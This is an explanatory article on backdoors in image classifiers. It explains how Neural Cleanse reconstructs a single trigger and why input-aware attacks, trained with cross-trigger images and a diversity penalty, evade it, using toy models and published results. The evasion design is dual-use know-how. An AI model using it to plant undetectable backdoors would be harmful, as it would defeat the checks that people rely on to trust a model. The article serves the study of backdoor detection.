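# Why searching for a single trigger from a random start misses backdoors whose trigger depends on the input image

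## How does a detector search for a hidden trigger?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as a digit, a kind of traffic sign or a person's name. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts using labelled examples. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger is a change to the image, such as a sticker or a few altered pixels. When it is present, the model returns a class the attacker chose, called the target class. On ordinary images the model works as it should. Many papers call backdoors Trojans.

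The best-known detectors try to expose a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger. They start from random noise and adjust one pattern until applying it to any test image makes the model predict the same class. This method suits attacks that use one pattern for all images. Some attackers instead compute a separate trigger from each image, so the single pattern the detector is looking for may not exist.

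### BadNets, and the person who receives the model

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the classic demonstration of a backdoor attack. The victim lacks the computing power to train a network and either pays someone else to do it or downloads a finished model. The victim usually fixes the network's architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and must train the behaviour into the existing network's weights. To do this, the attacker stamps the trigger on a share of the training images, changes their labels to the target class, and trains the network on these images together with the unmodified ones.

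Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. One of the triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the normal images. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, they trained a network to return the second digit whenever an image of the first carried the pixel. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, which classified 99.5% of them correctly. The attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, was at least 99.91%.

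The second experiment used US traffic signs and triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. With any of the three, the network classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the honest network's 90%. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network returned "speed limit" with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

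The victim checks the model by measuring its accuracy on images she has kept back, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The backdoored model passes because none of those images carries the trigger. Most of the detection literature puts the defender in the same position. She has the trained model, a modest number of clean, correctly labelled images, and some computing power, but no triggered images. She does not know which class is the target, or whether there is a backdoor at all.

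### Neural Cleanse, step by step

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats this problem as one of optimisation. If class t is the attacker's target, then adding some change to an image makes the model return t. The defender can look for that change by proposing one, applying it to her clean images, measuring how far the model's output moves towards t, and improving the proposal. This is trigger search, also called trigger inversion or reverse engineering.

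A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern p is a full-size image, with a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how much of the pattern shows through there. Stamping the candidate on an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Take a pixel with brightness 40 in the image and 250 in the pattern. With a mask value of 0 it stays at 40, with a mask value of 1 it becomes 250, and with 0.1 it becomes 61. The attacks known at the time used only zeros and ones. Wang and colleagues allowed values in between because the search needs to make small adjustments and follow their effect.

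The mask m and the pattern p do not depend on the image x, so the candidate trigger is a shared pattern, the same for every image.

The search then minimises a loss with two terms:

Σ ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

The sum runs over the defender's clean images. The vector f(x′) contains the model's class probabilities, and ℓ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class t. An image adds nothing to the loss if that probability is 1, about 0.7 if it is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Images that the candidate trigger does not yet move to class t therefore dominate the sum. The second term, |m|, adds up all the mask values to measure how much of the image the trigger overwrites. A 4-by-4 opaque square has size 16. The weight λ sets how strongly the search penalizes larger triggers.

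At each step, the computer calculates how a small change in each entry of m and p would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to lower it. The model's weights stay fixed. The lead author's released code (Wang, 2018, *visualizer.py*) also adjusts the penalty weight λ on a schedule. By default, λ starts at zero so that the search first finds any trigger that works. Once the candidate has sent at least 99% of the images to class t for ten rounds, the penalty switches on. From then on, λ rises after ten successful rounds in a row and falls after ten unsuccessful ones. The program keeps the smallest mask that met the 99% threshold.

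The paper doesn't specify a starting mask or pattern, and Wang's code takes both as arguments from the caller. Defenders usually start with random values for both, since they don't know the trigger's place, shape or colour. The search then lowers the loss step by step, but it may not reach the lowest point. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues attribute this to the stamping formula. Because m and p multiply each other, the loss has several dips where the search can get stuck.

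The defender does not know the target class, so she runs the search once for each class. This takes 10 runs for digits and 1,283 for a face-recognition model that Wang and colleagues tested. The face-recognition search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, at 14.6 seconds per class. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every run early, then finishing only the runs for the 100 classes with the smallest masks so far and for 100 random classes as a comparison.

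### Why the detector compares sizes

A pattern that sends every image to class t does not by itself prove that the model has a backdoor. If every mask value is 1 and p is a photograph of a dog, every stamped image becomes that photograph, and a classifier that handles it correctly will return "dog" every time. So if the pattern is allowed to be large enough, the search can succeed for any class the model recognises, with or without a backdoor.

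In practice, a change much smaller than a whole photograph can mislead a clean model. An adversarial perturbation is a small, optimised change to an image that makes a model err, whether or not the model has a backdoor. A classifier in effect divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. An image has thousands of pixel values that can change at once, so the border of another region is often close in some direction, and the gradient of the loss points towards it. A typical adversarial perturbation works on one image and fails on others, but researchers have also found universal perturbations, each of which misleads a model on many images. Gu and colleagues liken adversarial inputs to bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor is something an attacker added.

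Tao and colleagues took a model with no planted trigger, trained on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet, and searched for a pattern that would make it classify sea turtles as kangaroos. Their own method found one that changed 822 pixels and caused the model to classify 70% of unseen loggerhead turtle photographs as kangaroos. The pattern found by Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels and worked on 28%. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes such "natural" Trojans as shortcuts that a model learns from its training data, such as an association between cows and grass. Natural Trojans are a persistent source of false alarms for any method that treats a small working pattern as evidence of an attack.

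The defender can compare classes by the size of the smallest pattern that sends every image to each class. If the attacker trained in a trigger of size 16 that works on every image, the smallest such pattern for the target class cannot be larger than 16, because the trigger itself qualifies. Neural Cleanse depends just as heavily on the other classes needing far larger patterns, which is generally true in practice but not guaranteed.

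### The anomaly index

After the last run, the defender has one mask size per class and checks whether any is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use medians for this check because one extreme value shifts both the mean and the standard deviation. They take the median of the mask sizes, measure each class's distance from it, and take the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations for normally distributed data.

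Here is the calculation for a model with ten classes and invented mask sizes.

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 73 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 58 | 9 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 79 | 12 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 61 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 70 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 12 | 55 | 6.18 |
| 7 | 68 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 75 | 8 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 63 | 4 | 0.45 |

The two middle mask sizes are 66 and 68, so the median is 67. The distances from that median, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 55, and their median is 6. The divisor is 1.4826 × 6, or about 8.9, so class 6 gets an index of 55 / 8.9 ≈ 6.2.

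Wang and colleagues flag a class when its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, since an unusually large mask only means that the class is hard to reach. Under a normal distribution, a value with an index above 2 has a better than 95% chance of being an outlier. Mask sizes are not normally distributed (they cannot be negative, for example), so the threshold is better read as a rule of thumb. In the example, with the other nine sizes fixed, class 6 would be flagged with a mask of 49 but not with a mask of 50.

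### The assumption underneath

Class 6 stands out because its mask is tiny, but a backdoor guarantees a tiny mask only if one small pattern works on nearly every image. The search requires such a pattern because it stamps the same m and p on all the images and discards any candidate that moves fewer than 99% of them to the target class. Suppose the model in the example has a backdoor that targets class 6, but the search fails to find a small pattern and returns a mask of size 64. The index for class 6 drops to 0.4, no other class comes near 2, and the defender accepts the model.

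Wang and colleagues knew that an attacker could try to violate parts of this assumption, and they tested several ways of doing so, the most direct of which was to use a larger trigger. On a traffic-sign model with 32-by-32-pixel images, they gradually enlarged a white square. Once it exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the detector could no longer distinguish the target class from the others. The limit was higher for a face model with many classes (39% of the image) and about the same for a digit model (18%).

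They also planted a separate backdoor for each of several classes. The median comparison of trigger sizes assumes that most classes are clean. On the traffic-sign model, it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own trigger. The search still recovered all of those triggers, so a defender could have caught them by inspecting the recovered patterns by eye.

Their remaining tests are more relevant to the requirement that one pattern work on every image. When a model had nine triggers for the same target class, each a white square in a different position, a single run found only one. Three rounds of detection and repair brought every trigger's success rate below 5%. They also built a "partial" backdoor, whose trigger works only on images from one source class. The ordinary search is poorly suited to this backdoor because it looks for a pattern that also works on images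 from all the other classes. They therefore searched every pair of source and target class separately. This worked on a digit model, but it multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Each pair still gets one pattern, which has to work on every image of the source class.

### What it found in 2019

The main test in the 2019 paper covered six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four of the models, trained on digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces, had BadNets-style backdoors. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack that used triggers designed to excite particular neurons. Those triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image.

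All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. The method flagged the attack's target class in every backdoored model. It also flagged 23 classes that were not targets in the face model with 1,283 classes, and one in another face model. Wang and colleagues did not think this a serious problem, arguing that these classes really were easier to reach than the rest.

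In the simple cases, the recovered patterns were close to the originals. The search returned a mask of size 12 for digits and 14.7 for traffic signs, where the attacker's square had size 16, and both masks were in the same corner of the image as the square. In the two models from the earlier attack, the search returned much smaller masks in a different part of the image from the real trigger. One had size 311 where the original trigger had size 3,481, and the other had size 574 where the original had size 3,598. These substitutes set off the backdoor just as well as the original triggers. The search can therefore detect a backdoor without finding the attacker's trigger, as long as it finds a small pattern that sets off the backdoor on nearly every image.

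This evidence reflects the period in which the paper was published. The paper tested only six models, and the trigger in each was a fixed patch or mark that was the same on each image. Its extra tests with noisy squares, triangles and checkerboards changed only the patch's appearance.

### Later versions of the search

Others built on Neural Cleanse, mostly to make the search faster or to find a better pattern. ABS, also from 2019, first stimulates individual neurons to see which ones push the output towards one class, then searches only for triggers that excite those neurons. K-Arm gives more search steps to the classes that look promising. Pixel, by Tao and colleagues, drops the mask and optimises the change to each pixel directly. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) searches for several different candidates and favours those with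 a simple, connected shape, because the space of possible triggers is enormous.

Reese and colleagues call trigger search arguably the most successful method in their programme's competitive rounds, but they list among its limits that it "assumes that the trigger is consistent and small". *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one behind Neural Cleanse) traces this limit to the stamping formula, which most later methods inherited along with its fixed mask and pattern. The same team's earlier paper, *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), had pointed out that the formula can represent a coloured patch but not a trigger that changes from one image to the next.

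## What does it mean for a trigger to depend on the image?

Neural Cleanse looks for one mask and one pattern that work on every image. An attacker can try to avoid leaving such a pattern by computing a new trigger from each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020) defined this kind of backdoor in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* and built it for three standard image collections to defeat the detectors of the time. They argue that a universal trigger is the weak point of earlier attacks.

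### The definition

The trigger in this attack has the same two parts as a candidate trigger in Neural Cleanse, a mask and a pattern, and the attacker stamps it on the image with the same formula. The attack adds a trigger generator g, a neural network that takes an image x and outputs a trigger g(x). The attacker submits B(x, g(x)), where B(x, t) is image x with trigger t stamped on it.

Nguyen and Tran call a backdoor input-aware if its trigger is a function of the image. A function can be constant, so this definition includes a generator that outputs the same yellow square for every image. They therefore define a strict version that also requires diversity and nonreusability.

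Diversity means that different images get different triggers, by a margin that grows with the difference between the images. There must be some number ε above zero such that, for every pair of images,

‖g(xⱼ) − g(xᵢ)‖ / ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ > ε

The double bars denote distance, such as the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. If ε is 0.1 and two images are 50 apart, their triggers must be more than 5 apart.

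Nonreusability means that a trigger fails on every image except its own. Nguyen and Tran write this as

f(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ for all i ≠ j

where f is the model and yᵢ is the correct class of image i. An image that carries another image's trigger must still get its correct class.

A toy example shows how a model could meet these conditions. Suppose the target class is "airplane" and the trigger is a small grey square in the corner whose brightness equals the average brightness of the rest of the picture. A photograph of a dog with average brightness 90 gets a square of brightness 90, and a photograph of a truck with average brightness 140 gets a square of brightness 140. The model returns "airplane" when the square matches the average and ignores the square otherwise, so it still classifies the dog photograph as a dog when the photograph carries the truck's square. The scheme fails for two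 pictures with the same average brightness, because they share a trigger. A generator that can fill a whole pattern with colours has many more possible triggers, so it can more easily give different images different ones.

Triggers can be diverse and still reusable. For example, an attacker could give every image a sticker of a slightly different colour and train the model to react to any sticker, so each sticker would work on every image. Nonreusability does imply some diversity. If images i and j had the same trigger, adding either image's trigger to image i would produce the same picture, and the model would have to return both the target class and the correct class for it, which is impossible unless image i already belongs to the target class. The diversity condition is stricter because it requires a minimum distance between triggers.

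### What the model learns in training

The attacker controls all of training, as in BadNets, and trains the generator and the classifier together. The attacker trains the classifier on clean images, images with their own triggers, and images with triggers generated for other images. The customer receives only the classifier.

The model learns its ordinary task from clean images with correct labels, and it learns the backdoor from images that carry their own triggers and are labeled as the target class. BadNets used only these two kinds of images. With a trigger generator, they would not be enough. All the patterns come from the same network, so the model could simply learn to react to anything that looks like the generator's output. Every trigger would then work on every image, which is what happened when Nguyen and Tran left out the triggers borrowed from other images.

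An image carrying a trigger generated for another image keeps its correct label. The generator's patterns therefore appear both on images labelled with the target class and on correctly labelled images, so the model can't predict the label from the presence of a pattern alone. It has to use the relation between the pattern and the image underneath it.

Both networks learn from the same classification errors, so the generator can move towards patterns that the classifier can easily match with their images. A separate penalty keeps the triggers diverse. It equals the distance between two images divided by the distance between their triggers, so it grows without limit as the triggers converge. Without this penalty, the generator outputs the same pattern for every image, and training fails because the same picture has contradictory labels.

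There is some evidence that the trained model combines trigger and image. Nguyen and Tran applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a model's answer, to traffic-sign models. For BadNets and two other earlier attacks, the highlights fell on the trigger. For the input-aware backdoor, they spread across the image, which Nguyen and Tran explain by the need to match the trigger to the image's content. This evidence is suggestive at best, because heat maps show which regions matter but reveal little about how the model combines them.

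### How far the triggers meet the definition

The cross-trigger test checks nonreusability by stamping each test image with a trigger generated from another image and counting how often the model still gives the correct class. Nguyen and Tran ran it on MNIST, on the German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, and on CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and automobiles. The target classes were the digit 0, the 20 speed-limit sign and the airplane, respectively.

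| Measure | GTSRB | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with another image's trigger | 96.80% | 95.25% | 88.16% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.27% | 99.54% | 94.65% |
| Attack success rate | 99.84% | 99.54% | 99.32% |

These results are for test images that neither network saw in training. The generator could make working triggers for new images, and the classifier recognised them.

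Under the definition, a trigger made for one image must always fail on another, and the backdoor falls somewhat short of that. On CIFAR-10, the model misclassified 11.84% of images carrying another image's trigger, compared with about 5% of images carrying no trigger. The accuracy figure does not separate images classified as the target, "airplane", from those given other wrong classes, and some errors may come from the pattern covering useful pixels. Another image's trigger therefore wrongly produced the target class at most 11.84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and at most 3.2% on GTSRB.

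An attacker has a good deal of control over how reusable triggers are, and can make them less reusable through training. When Nguyen and Tran raised the share of CIFAR-10 training images with borrowed triggers from 2.5% to 50%, accuracy on the cross-trigger test rose from about 80% to 93%.

The result also holds for a backdoor with many target classes. Nguyen and Tran trained models to label an image as the next class in the list whenever it carried its own trigger. The attack succeeded at least 93.16% of the time on all three datasets. When images carried triggers made for other images, the models correctly classified 89.40% of CIFAR-10 images and slightly over 94% of images in each of the other two datasets.

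A trigger can still work when it doesn't match the image pixel for pixel. Lightly blurring the CIFAR-10 images cut clean accuracy from 94.65% to 69.30%, but the single-target attack still succeeded 99.61% of the time. With many target classes, blurring reduced both clean accuracy and attack success to roughly 67 or 68%. The drop in attack success is expected in that case, because the attacker's target class depends on the image's true class, which the model can no longer recognise reliably.

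All of these figures are for triggers that the generator produced. The cross-trigger test tries no other patterns, so even if the score is high, another pattern might work on many images at once.

### Warps, hidden messages and learned noise

Much of the literature uses the broader term "sample-specific" for any backdoor whose pixel changes differ from image to image. Tests of detectors often use three such attacks, WaNet, ISSBA and LIRA. Each applies a fixed function to every image, and none includes the cross-trigger case in its training, so a result against one of them may not hold for the strictly input-aware backdoor.

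*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly. It draws a random displacement for each point of a coarse grid, interpolates between the points to get a smooth field over the whole image, and moves the pixels accordingly. The attacker chooses this field once and uses it for every image.

The visible change still varies between images because it depends on the pixel values being moved. Suppose the warp gives each pixel in a row of four the value of its right-hand neighbour and leaves the last one alone. The row 40, 40, 200, 200 becomes 40, 200, 200, 200, so only the second pixel changes, by 160. A row of four 90s does not change at all. The row 200, 40, 40, 200 becomes 40, 40, 200, 200, so the first and third pixels change. WaNet's displacements are subtler, since they vary across the image and can move a pixel by a fraction of its width.

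WaNet has a third kind of training image that is easy to confuse with the cross-trigger case. The attacker adds random noise to the displacement field, warps an image with the result, and keeps the correct label, which trains the model to ignore other warps. On CIFAR-10, the model classified 93.55% of these images correctly, compared with 94.15% of clean images. The attacker's own warp is designed to be reusable across images, and its success rate was 99.55%. The noisy warps serve a different purpose from cross-trigger images. Without them, the model learned pixel-level side effects of the warping, which Neural Cleanse could find.

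ISSBA, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), uses an encoder to write a short string, such as the name of the target class, into an image as faint noise. The attacker trains the encoder alongside a decoder that reads the string back. The noise depends on the image, even though the string stays the same. The attacker then adds encoded images with the target label to the training data, and the victim trains the classifier in the usual way.

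This attacker needs less control over training than the one in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*. Li and colleagues argue that the earlier method requires control over the training loss, which greatly reduces its threat in practice. This objection is stronger when a victim trains on someone else's data than when the victim downloads a finished model, because whoever made the model controlled its training.

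Li and colleagues also use a weaker definition. They call an attack sample-specific if any two different images have different triggers, however small the difference and even if a trigger also works on other images. They did test for reuse, by adding the noise computed for one test image to another, and the results depended on the dataset. The attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on photographs of 100 celebrities. They suggest that faces resemble one another, so noise made for one also works on the next.

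In a further experiment, they ran the encoder on photographs from an unrelated collection and on images of pure random noise. The classifier assigned at least 99.9% of the results to the target class, so it appears to respond to the encoder's mark on almost any image.

*LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) learns its noise together with the classifier. It turns an image x into x + g(x), where g is a network that may change each pixel only by a tiny amount. Training first alternates between improving g and improving the classifier, then freezes g and continues with the classifier alone. The attack success rate rounded to 100% on all four image datasets tested. Forty people shown a mixture of clean and altered traffic signs answered wrongly 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The figure for WaNet was 28%.

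The classifier's loss in LIRA has one term for clean images and one for images with their own noise. Neither term penalises noise that also works on other images. In practice the generator varies its noise between images, but the loss doesn't require the classifier to respond only when the noise matches the image. *DeBackdoor* (2025), which presents a detection method, reports that models backdoored with sample-specific triggers can also learn triggers that work on any image, as a by-product, and gives LIRA as an example.

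### One function behind all the triggers

*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), a paper on another detector, notes in an appendix that sample-specific triggers all come from a common embedding function δ, which takes a clean image x and returns the triggered one. "Sample-specific" means only that the difference δ(x) − x varies with x. The strictly input-aware backdoor also fits this description, with δ(x) = B(x, g(x)).

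An attacker who wants to use the backdoor on new images practically needs such a function. If she instead invented an unrelated trigger for each training image and had the model memorise the pairs, she would have no trigger for a new image. The success rates on unseen test images depend on a rule that both the generator and the classifier can apply to new images.

A definition of image-dependent triggers that only requires the pixel change to vary between images is too loose, because it also covers the classic BadNets patch. An opaque white square adds 215 to a pixel of brightness 40 but only 55 to a pixel of brightness 200. The mask and pattern in the formula, however, are the same for every image.

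The attacks also differ in how much a defender must recover to know the function. For a patch, the defender needs its position, shape and colours. Nguyen and Tran's main WaNet experiments build the whole displacement field from a 4-by-4 grid with two numbers at each point, or 32 numbers in all. *DeBackdoor* takes advantage of this by searching over the warp's settings instead of pixels. For ISSBA, LIRA and the input-aware backdoor, the function is a neural network with all its weights. Xiang and colleagues called accurately recovering such a complex function an open problem.

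Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, propose a new attack of this type that uses a learned function, and group earlier ones by how the attacker obtains the trigger. In their grouping, the attacker chooses the trigger at design time in WaNet and ISSBA, and optimises it in LIRA and the input-aware backdoor. This grouping does not separate attacks by whether a trigger made for one image can be reused on another. LIRA and the input-aware backdoor both learn their triggers, but only the input-aware backdoor trains the model to reject a trigger made for a different image.

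| Backdoor | Is the pattern fixed? | Is the function fixed? | Does a trigger work on other images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WaNet | No, pixel changes vary | Yes, one warp for all images | Yes, the same warp works throughout |
| ISSBA | No | Yes, one encoder and one message | 23.3% of the time on ImageNet, 98.1% on faces |
| LIRA | No | Yes, one noise network | Training does not prevent it |
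| Strictly input-aware | No | Yes, one trigger generator | Rarely; the model stays correct on 88 to 97% of images |

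## Why can no single pattern stand in for such a trigger?

A BadNets patch works on every image, but an input-aware backdoor needs a different pattern for each one. Neural Cleanse is built for triggers like the BadNets patch, and its guarantee does not hold for input-aware backdoors.

Wang and colleagues' inequality guarantees that the smallest pattern that works on every image is no larger than the attacker's trigger. An input-aware backdoor gives a separate inequality for each image x: the smallest pattern that sends x to the target class is no larger than g(x), the trigger for x. These inequalities do not limit the size of a pattern that works on every image, because a pattern that works on one image may fail on another.

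### The argument, step by step

Nguyen and Tran explain that Neural Cleanse misses their attack because the trigger varies from image to image, so no small pattern can activate the attack on all inputs.

1. The search considers only constant patterns. It stamps the same mask and pattern on every image.
2. The backdoored model returns the target class when the trigger matches the image underneath it.
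3. A trigger generated for one image therefore fails on nearly all the others.
4. The search adds up the loss over all the defender's images. Each of the attacker's triggers has a low loss on its own image and a high loss on the rest, so its total is poor.
5. The search therefore moves away from the attacker's triggers. It ends at some other pattern that sends the images to the target class, typically one large enough to overwrite much of what they show.
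6. Clean classes need patterns of about the same size, so the target class does not stand out. Its anomaly index stays below 2, and the defender accepts the model.

The way the attacker trains the model and a test with STRIP both suggest, in part, that the model responds to a match between the trigger and the image. STRIP is a detector that examines incoming images instead of the model. It blends a suspicious image with several clean ones and records how much the model's predictions vary. A fixed trigger usually still works after the blending, so the model keeps returning the target class. When Nguyen and Tran ran STRIP on their own attack, the predictions varied about as much as a clean model's. They think this happens because blending changes the image so that the trigger no longer matches it.

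Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) also provide independent evidence, in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, that triggers fail on other images. They retrained the attack with Nguyen and Tran's code and added two datasets with much larger images. When images carried another image's trigger, the models still correctly classified 82.5% of faces and 81.3% of photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The same models correctly classified only 89.8% and 83.5% of clean images, so on ImageNet another image's trigger lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

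Such a trigger scores badly in the search. In a hypothetical test on 100 images from outside the target class, a BadNets square that gives the target class a probability of 0.99 on each image has a total loss of about 1. An input-aware trigger made for one of the images might send 12 of them to the target class and leave the other 88 with a target probability of 0.01. Those 88 add about 405 to the loss. The trigger's 12% success rate is also far below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires.

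We know what the search finds instead more from experience than from logic. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse in effect looks for the smallest adversarial patch, one that misleads a model on many images whether or not the model has a backdoor. The method tacitly assumes that such patches are big in clean models and that triggers are small. If no small trigger works on all images, the search may still find a big patch.

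In their WaNet paper, Nguyen and Tran show a big patch that Neural Cleanse found for the class "airplane" on a clean CIFAR-10 model. It was roughly airplane-shaped and big enough to rewrite the content of any image. If the search on an input-aware model ends at a similar pattern, the target class gets a mask of ordinary size.

### An illustration with eight features

The search is easier to follow in a toy model. This one is an invented illustration, far simpler than any real classifier.

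Each image has eight features, c₁ to c₈. Each feature is +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance, so there are 256 equally likely images. A trigger is a list of eight values, p₁ to p₈, each between −1 and 1. The backdoor fires, meaning that the model returns the target class, when

c₁·p₁ + c₂·p₂ + … + c₈·p₈ > 7

The attacker copies each image's features into its trigger, so p = c. Every product is then 1, so the sum is 8 and the backdoor fires on every image.

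If one image's trigger is put on another image, each feature on which the two images differ turns a +1 in the sum into a −1, lowering the sum by 2. A single difference brings the sum down to 6, and the backdoor does not fire. A fixed pattern of +1s and −1s therefore activates the backdoor on exactly one image in 256.

Allowing values between −1 and 1 does not let a fixed pattern fire on two different images. Where the images differ on a feature, the pattern's value counts positively in one sum and negatively in the other, so it adds nothing to their combined total. Each of the remaining features, of which there are at most seven, adds at most 2. The combined total therefore cannot exceed 14, so the two sums cannot both be above 7, as firing on both images would require.

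A defender who knows none of this might look for one p that lowers the average logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(7 − s)), where s is the sum above. This is the cross-entropy from Neural Cleanse for a model with two possible answers. The table shows how well one image's true trigger works on all 256 images.

| Features that differ | Number of images | Sum s | Loss on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.31 |
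| 1 | 8 | 6 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 28 | 4 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 56 | 2 | 5.01 |
| 4 | 70 | 0 | 7.00 |
| 5 | 56 | −2 | 9.00 |
| 6 | 28 | −4 | 11.00 |
| 7 | 8 | −6 | 13.00 |
| 8 | 1 | −8 | 15.00 |

An exact copy of one of the attacker's own triggers has an average loss of 7.02. This is slightly worse than using no trigger, because a pattern of eight zeros gives s = 0 on every image and an average loss of 7.00.

No pattern has a lower average loss than the all-zero pattern. The average loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, meaning that its value midway between two patterns is never higher than the average of its values at the two. It is also the same for any pattern p and its negative −p, because for every image c there is an equally likely image −c. Zero lies midway between p and −p, so its loss cannot be higher than theirs. The bowl has no flat directions, so zero is the only lowest point. A search that takes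 small enough steps downhill will end there from any start, and the all-zero pattern triggers the backdoor on none of the images.

At p = 0, the gradient step for each image moves the pattern towards that image's own features, and every step is the same size. Half the steps raise p₁ and half lower it, and the same is true of the other seven values, so the steps cancel out.

With only one image, nothing cancels. Starting from zeros, one step of size 1 takes the pattern to 0.999·c, the sum reaches 7.99 and the backdoor fires. This would not help a defender much with a real model, because an ordinary adversarial perturbation can send a single image to almost any class, even when the model is clean. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on many images in order to filter out such perturbations.

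The defender can instead keep all the images and search for a rule. Let p = W·c, where W is an 8-by-8 table of numbers that turns an image's features c into a trigger p. If W starts at zero, the first step changes the entry in row i and column j in proportion to the average of cᵢ·cⱼ over the images. That average is 0 for two different features and 1 for a feature multiplied by itself, since every feature is +1 or −1. Only the diagonal grows, and it stops at 1 because trigger values cannot exceed 1. W is then the identity, which copies c into p, so the same rule fires the backdoor on all 256 images even though they have no trigger in common.

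The threshold of 7 makes the toy model stricter than the real attack, where a trigger made for one image sometimes works on another. With a threshold of 3, the backdoor tolerates two mismatched features, and a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s fires on 37 images, or 14%, close to the upper limit of 11.84% implied by the CIFAR-10 results. For any threshold of zero or more, a fixed pattern can fire on at most half the images, because for each image with a sum of s, there is another with a sum of −s.

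The toy example leaves out the ordinary ways of reaching the target class. On a real model, a pattern of zeros would fail Neural Cleanse's 99% requirement because it changes nothing. To meet the requirement, the search would have to find a different pattern, such as an airplane drawn over every picture.

### What Nguyen and Tran's tests found

Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on their input-aware models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. All three passed, with an anomaly index below 2. The models that label each triggered image as the next class in the list also passed, but that result adds little because Neural Cleanse would probably miss even a fixed patch in those models. It searches for a pattern that moves images of all classes to one target, and in those models a trigger moves only one class to any given target.

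Nguyen and Tran ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what that part does. They retrained the CIFAR-10 model without the cross-trigger images, which carry another image's trigger but keep their correct label. Clean accuracy and attack success stayed the same, but accuracy on the cross-trigger test fell from 88.16% to around 10%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model that gave every image the same label would score exactly 10%. Nearly every trigger must therefore have worked on nearly every image. Neural Cleanse detected this model's backdoor with an anomaly index of 9.43.

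They also removed the diversity penalty, first alone and then together with the cross-trigger images.

| Version of the attack | Do triggers differ between images? | Does a trigger work on other images? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | Yes | Rarely | Passes Neural Cleanse |
| No cross-trigger images | Yes | Nearly always | Caught, index 9.43 |
| No diversity penalty | No | The training labels conflict | Training fails, accuracy stays at 10% |
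| Neither | No | Yes | Behaves like an ordinary BadNets model |

The first two rows suggest that the backdoor evades Neural Cleanse because its triggers are not reusable. In both versions, the generator bases each trigger on the image, and the diversity penalty keeps the triggers different. If variation between images were enough to evade Neural Cleanse, both models should have evaded it. The model with reusable triggers was clearly detected, as the inequality from Wang and colleagues would suggest. Any one of its triggers worked as a constant pattern on almost every image, so the search only had to find one of them, or something smaller.

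Still, this is one ablation on one dataset, with a single reported index for the retrained model. A steady fall in the index as triggers became less reusable would be stronger evidence. Nguyen and Tran published accuracy figures but no anomaly indices for their CIFAR-10 models with different shares of cross-trigger images.

Removing the cross-trigger images makes the triggers reusable, but it also means the model no longer trains on correctly labelled images that contain trigger-like patterns. Training on such images might by itself teach the model to ignore stray patterns, including small ones that would otherwise send many images to the target class. The CIFAR-10 ablation therefore cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

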